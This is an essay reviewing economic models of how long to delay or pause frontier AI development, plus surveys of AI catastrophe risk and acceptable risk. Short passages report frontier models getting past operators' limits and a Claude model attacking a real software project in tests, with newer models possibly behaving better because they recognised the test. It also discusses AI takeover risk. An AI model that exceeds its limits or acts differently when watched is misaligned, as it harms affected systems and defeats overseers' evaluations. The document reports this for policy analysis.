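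In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models a regulator who makes two promises about AI development before knowing how productive safety research is. The first is to keep risk below a ceiling each month. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. To guarantee both, the regulator needs a rule that keeps them at every level of research productivity it cannot rule out.

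### State hazard and step hazard

In the model, a laboratory running at full speed gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so capability growth accelerates. At full speed, the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, lasts 18 months. Half of the increase in capability over that period comes in the last three months.

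*State hazard* is the danger of operating a model. It accumulates with each month of use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, not how long that takes. Gan compares the two to the dangers of mountaineering, where each day in thin air and each stretch of the climb carry risk. A climber who goes half as fast spends twice as many days at high altitude but climbs the same distance.

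Going slower therefore doesn't make development safer by itself. It adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. What lowers the risk is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the extra time, which reduces both hazards for every later model:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−knowledge).

At the productivity Gan assumes, a month of safety research with the usual 5 percent of the laboratory's computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so if the laboratory put all of it into safety research, 20 times the usual share, it would learn only about 2.7 times as fast.

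### The shortest time in which anyone could meet the ceiling

In the main example, the ceiling on the hazard from all companies together is 0.0492 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. A hazard can be above 1 because it is a rate, and at 2.82 a month a catastrophe would have a 94 percent chance of happening within a month. The regulator can work out whether there is enough time to reduce the hazard to the ceiling.

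1. Cutting a hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
2. With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes 17.2 months.
3. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18-month takeoff period and the 12 months of permitted delay.
4. If safety research is less than 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed, even 30 months are not enough.

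Below 0.57, no policy can keep both promises, however cleverly it times the pauses or divides the computing power. In general,

shortest time = ln(final hazard ÷ ceiling) ÷ (productivity × fastest rate of learning),

where the fastest rate of learning is 0.236 a month and a productivity of 1 is the assumed one. The table applies this formula to several productivities. Its last column turns the formula round to find the lowest ceiling that anyone could hope to meet within 30 months.

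| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Shortest time to meet the ceiling of 0.0492 | Lowest conceivable ceiling within 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 0.002 a month |
| 0.57 | 30 months | 0.05 a month |
| 0.5 | 34 months | 0.08 a month |
| 0.25 | 69 months | 0.5 a month |
| 0.1 | 172 months | 1.4 a month |
| 0 | no end | 2.8 a month |

The last row is the pure worst case, where the productivity of safety research could be arbitrarily low. The regulator then cannot promise any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard. Worst-case reasoning is as unhelpful here as maximin was in choosing between two years and ten. A definite answer requires ruling out the worst cases first, and that takes evidence about how well safety research works.

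The shortest time depends less on the strictness of the risk ceiling than on the productivity of safety research. A ceiling of one in a million a month is about 49,000 times stricter than one of 0.0492, but at the assumed productivity it would raise the shortest time only from 17 months to 63. Cutting productivity to a quarter of the assumed level, with the ceiling still at 0.0492, would raise it slightly more.

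### Learning first and then replaying development

The necessary condition is generous because it lets the laboratory spend 30 months on safety research without developing anything. Gan also describes a policy that a laboratory could carry out, called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance capability. It then follows the original 18-month development path, a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, repeating the path takes 12.5 percent of it instead of 50, leaving 87.5 percent for safety research.

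Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At exactly 0.69 times, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed example. At the assumed productivity, it leaves a 2 percent risk. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, the model neither provides a policy under which both promises hold nor shows that none exists.

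Learn-then-replay depends on what researchers learn from weaker models still helping to protect people from stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless over the takeoff period, the policy needs research to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed. Amodei raised a similar objection to pausing in 2023. The models available at the start of the takeoff period are far more capable than those that existed then, but nobody knows how much of what researchers learn from them will apply to later models.

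Customers also get no services for 30 months under this policy, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received. A regulator with enough evidence to rule out any productivity below the assumed level needs only 7.5 months of learning. The laboratory can then give customers 39 percent of its computing power while it replays development, and they lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. This policy leaves a risk of 8 percent, compared with 2 percent under the stricter one.

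Gan reports the lost services and the risk side by side without converting one into the other. In that respect, the model gives a delay without a full cost-benefit analysis. But a regulator choosing between the two policies still has to decide whether reducing the risk by six percentage points is worth losing about nine percent of five years' services. Most people who take the figures seriously would say yes, since six points amount to nearly 500 million expected deaths if the catastrophe kills everyone.

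### Where the ceiling comes from

Gan started with the 12 months of delay that rivalry was supposed to allow and derived the ceiling from them. The ceiling is the level at which a laboratory that slows down just enough to comply uses exactly those 12 months at the assumed productivity. It comes to about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. That is close to the 1 percent in the AI Futures Project's example, but Gan's figure isn't based on a judgment about how much risk people should tolerate.

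The 75 percent risk at full speed is also the AI Futures Project's judgment, and many forecasters give much lower figures. When Gan reruns the model with a full-speed risk of 5 percent, the matching ceiling falls from 0.0492 to 0.0018 a month, while the productivities of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same. Oddly, then, a regulator who thought AI far less dangerous would plan the same year of delay and hold the laboratory to a stricter ceiling. In an argument based on a tolerable level of risk, the lower estimate would shorten the delay.

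The assumed productivity is also a judgment. Gan treats the fall from 75 to 40 percent in the example by Lifland and colleagues as the effect of a 12-month pause, then calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. A regulator who asks whether productivity exceeds 0.57 is therefore comparing an unmeasured quantity with a guess. The model can still show which measurement would matter most. Gan calls these figures judgments, not estimates, and the formula for the shortest time holds whatever numbers go into it.

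The results change only moderately if the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18. The necessary productivity falls to 0.50, and the productivity necessary for learn-then-replay falls to 0.59. But customers would then go without service for 48 months and lose 43 percent of five-year value.

### Keeping the ceiling or keeping the date

If safety research is less productive than assumed, a regulator has to accept either a longer delay or more risk. A ceiling on the hazard lengthens the delay, while fixing the shares of computing power keeps the schedule but raises the risk. The table compares the two kinds of rule when safety research is as productive as assumed, half as productive and a quarter as productive. The fixed shares are 7.7 percent for capability research, 25 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. To make the rows comparable, Gan adjusts the hazards so that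 the risk at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity | Ceiling: delay | Ceiling: total risk | Fixed shares: delay | Fixed shares: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 65 percent | 12 months | 16 percent |
| 0.5 | 25 months | 82 percent | 12 months | 40 percent |
| 0.25 | 52 months | 95 percent | 12 months | 60 percent |

The ceiling performs poorly even though the laboratory obeys it. A laboratory that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling does so late in the takeoff period, after missing the chance to learn early. It then operates dangerous models for many months at a hazard just below the ceiling. When safety research is weak, the total risk over those months is greater than the risk from a fast takeoff.

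Learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling with the same 12-month delay. At the assumed productivity, it leaves a risk of 2 percent, compared with 65 percent for only slowing down at the ceiling. The two promises together guarantee only that total risk is at most 77 percent, slightly more than the risk at full speed with no rule. To reduce total risk, a regulator would do better to require early safety research.

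The worst case for fixed shares is that the laboratory learns nothing from safety research. They would then raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer at each level of capability.

A regulator can also begin with a limit on what customers lose. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan caps this loss at 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth, and looks for the division of computing power that lowers risk the most. Moving computing power early from customers to safety research cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying capabilities. Taking some from capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

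The regulator in that paper doesn't know how safety research works or how likely each possibility is, so Gan uses minimax regret to choose among rules that keep the shares of computing power constant. In the cases tested, committing to a rule in advance does only slightly worse than choosing after learning the truth, unless safety research also speeds up capabilities. Minimax regret could not select a date for building AI, but it can select a definite division of computing power here because somebody has already made a cost-benefit judgment about how much customers may lose.

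### What an extra month of pause is worth

A pause gives researchers time to gain knowledge that makes later models safer, but the current model goes on creating state hazard in the meantime. A month of pause lowers the total risk if

m × A > w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the current model. Bostrom's stopping rule has a similar form, but there the main cost of waiting is that people die of ordinary causes. The table works out both sides for pauses that start at different points in the 18 months, with the usual amount of safety research.

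| Start of the pause | Later hazard avoided per month | Hazard of waiting per month | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 16 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| Month 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

Early on, the current model is fairly harmless and nearly all the danger is still to come, so a month of research does a lot of good. By month 17, the current model is very dangerous and there is less danger left for new knowledge to prevent. A pause then raises the total risk, because people spend longer with a model that may already be beyond their control. Pausing starts to raise the total risk after month 15.9, or after month 16.7 if the laboratory moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety, or after month 14.8 if it gives all its computing power to customers.

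These results assume that the laboratory keeps operating its most capable model during the pause. If it could switch the model off and study it only under tight security, w would be much smaller and a late pause could still be worthwhile. The results also assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period, because AI that is still under control by then can help align its successors. If the danger continued afterwards, late research would have more harm to prevent.

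Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing down late is worth more than slowing down early, because smarter AI systems can help with the research. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its computing from capability work to safety research. If safety research stays equally productive and no knowledge is lost, the best time to start is immediately, and the pause cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Starting immediately is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent. A laboratory that aimed for the best moment and missed it by several months could lose far more than those three points, which supports Grace's case for pausing as soon as possible.

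Gan proves that if the laboratory repeats its original path after a pause, total risk is lowest with either no pause or one that uses all the time the deadline allows. When knowledge keeps its value, each month of research lowers the hazard still ahead and the hazard of waiting by the same proportion, so if the first month is worthwhile, so is the next. The risk calculation therefore sets no limit on the pause, whose length depends entirely on the estimate of how long a rival needs to catch up.

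A short early pause can reduce risk even if safety research produces no useful knowledge. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. A 12-month pause at the start therefore lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, but one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. This benefit is doubtful because it depends on the assumption that rushing from one model to the next doesn't make each step more dangerous. Ord fears such a rush when a moratorium lifts.

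### How long a rival leaves for a pause

The model uses the 12-month deadline instead of modelling a rival's behaviour. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan adds the rival as a second country, six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because at first about 81 percent of its progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. A leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months therefore loses its lead. Both time estimates are again the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the 81 percent follows from them.

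If both countries pause and continue their safety research, neither gains on the other, and the pause can last longer.

| What the two countries do | Global risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80 percent |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29 percent |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27 percent |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7 percent |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3 percent |
| Both pause for 48 months | 1.5 percent |

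These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff period, for instance because its AI can then defend the world against the other country's AI. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower also finishes, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent rather than 7 percent, because the follower learns about safety at only half the leader's basic rate and its AI is still dangerous when development resumes. Whether the danger ends when the leader finishes therefore matters more than whether the pause lasts two years or three. The figures also depend on takeoff speed. If takeoff takes 36 months at full speed, the risk is 26 percent after a 24-month mutual pause and 10 percent after a 36-month one.

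The risk keeps falling as the pause gets longer, but more and more slowly. The third year lowers it by about 4.4 percentage points and the fourth by only 0.8. Gan observes that "choosing a duration needs delay costs as well as risk". The fourth year is barely worthwhile by Carlsmith's threshold of 0.75 points a year, which counts the deaths of people now alive, but clearly worthwhile by his threshold of 0.1 points, which counts only other threats to civilisation. A longer wait may also be worthwhile by the lower threshold.

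An agreement might not last that long. While both countries obey it, their computing power keeps growing, so a follower that secretly resumed development would catch up faster the longer it had waited. Catching up would take 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader would therefore have less and less time to discover the cheating and respond, even though the gap in capability hadn't changed.

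To find out when an agreement would break down, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time. A cheater caught in time gets 1.0, because the other country resumes development. With these payoffs, cheating is unattractive if inspectors have at least a 32 percent chance of catching it in time. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance, and monitoring gets more expensive. After month 18.9, the necessary monitoring would cost more than the 1.5 each country gains from cooperating rather than racing.

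That date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until about month 32, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. If both countries also committed to doing the same safety research, cooperation would be worth more and could last until month 25.5. Cooperation would end sooner or never start between countries closer in computing power. Gan says there is no evidence for choosing the values behind the payoffs, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. But the shrinking time to respond doesn't depend on the payoffs, and it makes long pauses harder to sustain. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, has the United States and China pausing from 2035 to 2040. A pause that long would need monitoring that gets better or cheaper over time, or a limit on the growth of computing power.

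A risk ceiling can also increase risk when a rival is racing. If only the leader is under a ceiling, it slows down late in the takeoff period and the follower catches up, so two countries operate very capable and poorly understood models at once. This raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, so domestic regulators who promised their citizens a limit on monthly hazard could increase the danger to them. A rule that fixes the leader's shares at 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety lowers the global risk to 41 percent, because it spreads the delay over the whole period.

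### Speed limits for a firm that knows more than its regulator

A regulator may also not know what the company knows. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm deciding how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. Scaling up and waiting both help reveal which it is, but scaling up cannot be undone and waiting postpones the benefits. The firm may learn more than the regulator, and it may care less than society does about the harm or gain more than society does from success.

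Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date and which the regulator revises as new information arrives. The firm may go slower than the cap without penalty. If it does, it has probably seen a warning sign or expects to learn something important soon. Since the firm is at least as keen on the technology as society is, any reason strong enough to make the firm hold back is strong enough for society too. On average, the regulator therefore does at least as well as it would by controlling the technology directly with only its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among rules with the same guarantee, this is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

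The worst case here concerns the firm's knowledge and motives, not how dangerous the technology is. To set the cap, the regulator does a full cost-benefit analysis. It starts with a probability that the technology is harmful, weighs the expected benefits and harms of each path, discounts the future and chooses the best path. Suppose a harmful technology would do 19 times as much damage as a beneficial one would do good, and nobody can learn anything more. Under the rule with the best worst-case guarantee, the regulator should set the cap at zero if it puts the chance of harm above 5 percent, and set no cap if it puts the chance below that.

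The main model treats delay as a way to learn, but delay also gives people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo account for this by letting a harmful technology become beneficial at some rate, which may be lower once the technology is in large-scale use. The speed limit remains the best rule, but the regulator also needs to know this conversion rate to calculate the cap. The conversion rate is another form of the rate of safety progress, which Gan's regulator could only bound from below.

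The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. Their theorems don't settle whether it was premature, since a regulator who started with a higher estimate of the danger could have set the same kind of speed limit low enough to stop development in 2023. They leave where to set the limits to "democratic deliberation".

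## What surveys and forecasts say about the numbers needed

To calculate how long to delay AI, a regulator needs estimates of the risk of catastrophe, the rate of safety progress and the level of risk people will accept. Thousands of people have estimated the risk, and a few recent surveys have asked how much risk or delay people would accept. There are only guesses about the rate of safety progress, and the length of the delay depends heavily on it.

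### The risk of catastrophe

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Researchers answered one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. The medians in Grace's surveys range from 5 to 10 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the first version, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures. A regulator who starts from researchers'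 estimates therefore has to choose between the median and a mean more than three times as high.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist. They also did not specify what precautions people would take, which matters more for choosing a delay. A researcher who expects governments to impose a long pause might answer 5 percent for that reason. A regulator who used 5 percent as the risk without a pause would conclude that a short pause was enough.

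The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the first version and added the word "unimpeded". Their audience gave a mean of 50.5 percent before the event. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and AI had advanced in the more than two years since Grace's survey, so nobody can tell how much of the difference the extra word explains.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most did not name extinction. This is compatible with Grace's results, because someone who puts extinction at 5 percent may worry more about a smaller harm that seems almost certain. Grace's figures are getting old. She ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results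 as "coming soon".

Other estimates come from smaller groups and individuals. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. It recruited participants through professional networks, which may have attracted people already concerned about AI. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) cites forecasters who have done well in prediction tournaments, and Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety. In September 2026, CBS News reported one safety researcher's estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, the estimate covers the next ten years.

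| Whose estimate | Event | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5 percent |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 | 25 percent |
| Tournament forecasters | Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 2 to 12 percent |
| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI outside human control | Within 10 years | Median 33 percent |
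| National security practitioners, 2026 | At least 10 million deaths caused by AI | By 2050 | 26 percent of them say 10 percent or more |
| National security practitioners, 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | Within 50 years | Most say below 1 percent |
| Anthropic researcher, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within 10 years | More than 10 percent |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | During an 18-month takeoff period at full speed | 75 percent |

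Individual researchers' estimates differ as widely as those of the groups. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In October 2026, TIME reported that the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent.

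The practitioners' answers imply very different delays depending on which event counts as a catastrophe. If it is losing control of AI, their estimate of the starting risk is 33 percent, and reaching a target of 1 percent would take about five years even if safety work halved the risk each year. If it is extinction, most of them think the risk is already below 1 percent, so the same target would require no delay. They evidently expect people to survive most losses of control. Their estimates of the risk of losing control also vary widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent.

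Some of the remaining spread exists because the estimates assume different conditions. Someone who expects a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff, but only a one in three chance that such a takeoff happens, would put the overall risk from it at 25 percent. A government deciding whether to allow a full-speed takeoff needs the 75 percent figure. The AI Futures Project therefore asked the most useful question, but its answer is the judgment of one small group. Tournament forecasters have a public record of accuracy, but only on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction.

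### The rate of safety progress

Nobody has measured this rate, as Gan notes, and the 8.3 percent a month in Gan's model rests on the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation would leave a risk of 40 percent. That rate removes 64 percent of the remaining hazard each year, faster than even the optimistic rate of one half used in earlier examples. With a guess of 60 percent, the same method would have given about 3.6 percent a month, or 36 percent a year. Both guesses are plausible, and no experiment favours either.

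The observed behavior of AI systems gives indirect evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents in July and August 2026 in which frontier models got past the limits their operators had set and acted against real systems. These incidents show that safeguards fail, but not how quickly safety work is improving them. Measuring that would require comparing failures over time among models of similar ability.

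The UK AI Security Institute made one such comparison after a Claude model attacked a real software project during the institute's own tests. In October 2026, it reported that newer Claude models attacked less often when it replayed the scenario. The newer models also more often generated statements that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they recognised the test.

Even if attacks in such tests really fell by half, the risk of catastrophe might not. A newer model may do more damage each time it fails, and a catastrophe might come from a kind of failure that the test doesn't cover. To convert test results into a rate of safety progress, researchers would need to know what share of failures would lead to catastrophe, and they have no catastrophes to learn from. Warning signs might help, but the national security practitioners split 39 percent to 39 percent on whether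 reliable ones would appear before AI reaches human level.

Researchers could estimate how quickly safety work reduces risk by asking forecasters for the risk of launching a given system now and the risk of launching it after five more years of safety work. The ratio between each forecaster's two answers would give a rate, and the spread across forecasters would show how uncertain it is. These would still be judgments, but regulators would no longer have to infer the rate from one group's example.

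### The risk people will accept

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked the practitioners what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for the wealth and strategic advantage of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1 percent. Another 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Twenty-four percent were too uncertain to name a limit. Because the question tied the risk to benefits, anyone who named a limit was weighing the two against each other.

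The catastrophe in question was one that kills at least 10 million people. Extinction would kill about 800 times as many. If the risk people will accept shrinks in proportion as the harm grows, someone who would accept a 1 percent chance of 10 million deaths should accept only a 1 in 80,000 chance of extinction.

The survey's most quoted result compares these limits with the practitioners' own estimates of the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release, says that 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit. Of the 111 respondents, 56 gave both figures, so the 61 percent is about 34 people. Some of them chose the same range for both, so their estimates may be below their limits. About 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. They have a reason to want a delay, but to say how long it should last, they would need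 to know how fast safety is progressing.

Members of the public seem at least as cautious. Noetel reports on a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Asked about safety standards, 94 percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. At least 44 percent of the sample therefore wanted aviation's standard without refusing a far higher risk. The risk people will accept apparently depends a great deal on whether the question mentions what they would gain.

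### The delay people will support

In the Australian survey, 80 percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to giving an amount of delay. But the question specified how much the delay would reduce the risk, and a reduction that large in ten years requires removing about 21 percent of the remaining risk each year. If safety work removes only 10 percent each year, the risk after ten years would be 1.7 percent, and the survey doesn't show how many people would still support the delay.

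The respondents appear more willing to wait than Carlsmith's thresholds would justify. The ten-year delay lowers the risk by an average of 0.45 percentage points a year, which is between his thresholds of 0.75 points for people now alive and 0.1 points for the survival of civilisation. If a 50-year delay brought the same total reduction, it would average 0.09 points a year, slightly below the lower threshold. Many respondents also could not expect to live long enough to benefit from AI after a 50-year delay. Bostrom's calculation, which covers only how long people now alive will live, therefore either omits something many of them care about or includes benefits from AI that they don't expect.

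Other polls specify a condition for ending a pause instead of a length. In a survey of 1,509 American adults in mid-2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67 percent supported, and 16 percent opposed, a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven. A legislature could meet the first condition within months by passing a law, while the second might never be met. Nearly equal support for such different pauses suggests that many people endorsed the idea of a pause without thinking much about when it would end.

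Most polls ask whether AI development should be slower or faster, but not by how much. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. A person who wants two weeks of extra tests and a person who wants a thirty-year ban would both answer "too fast". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which rules out a ban but little else. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Someone who accepts a precautionary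 argument already wants to slow down, so these polls mainly show that a delay would have political support.

Surveys that ask about acceptable risk can contribute more. The European Commission treats the acceptable level of risk as a political matter, and a survey lets citizens take part in setting it. If a legislature chose a limit of 1 percent, it could cite the Australian results, and its opponents could challenge the sample or the wording. Opponents would find it much harder to challenge a number that officials or company executives had chosen in private. But the respondents chose their limits by weighing a catastrophe against longer lives, a stable climate or national advantage, not by deriving them from a precautionary principle. People in two countries could accept the same principle and still choose different limits.

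Someone also has to decide how to combine the answers. The median limit among practitioners who named one is between 1 and 5 percent, but a limit low enough for nine in ten of them would have to be below 1 percent.
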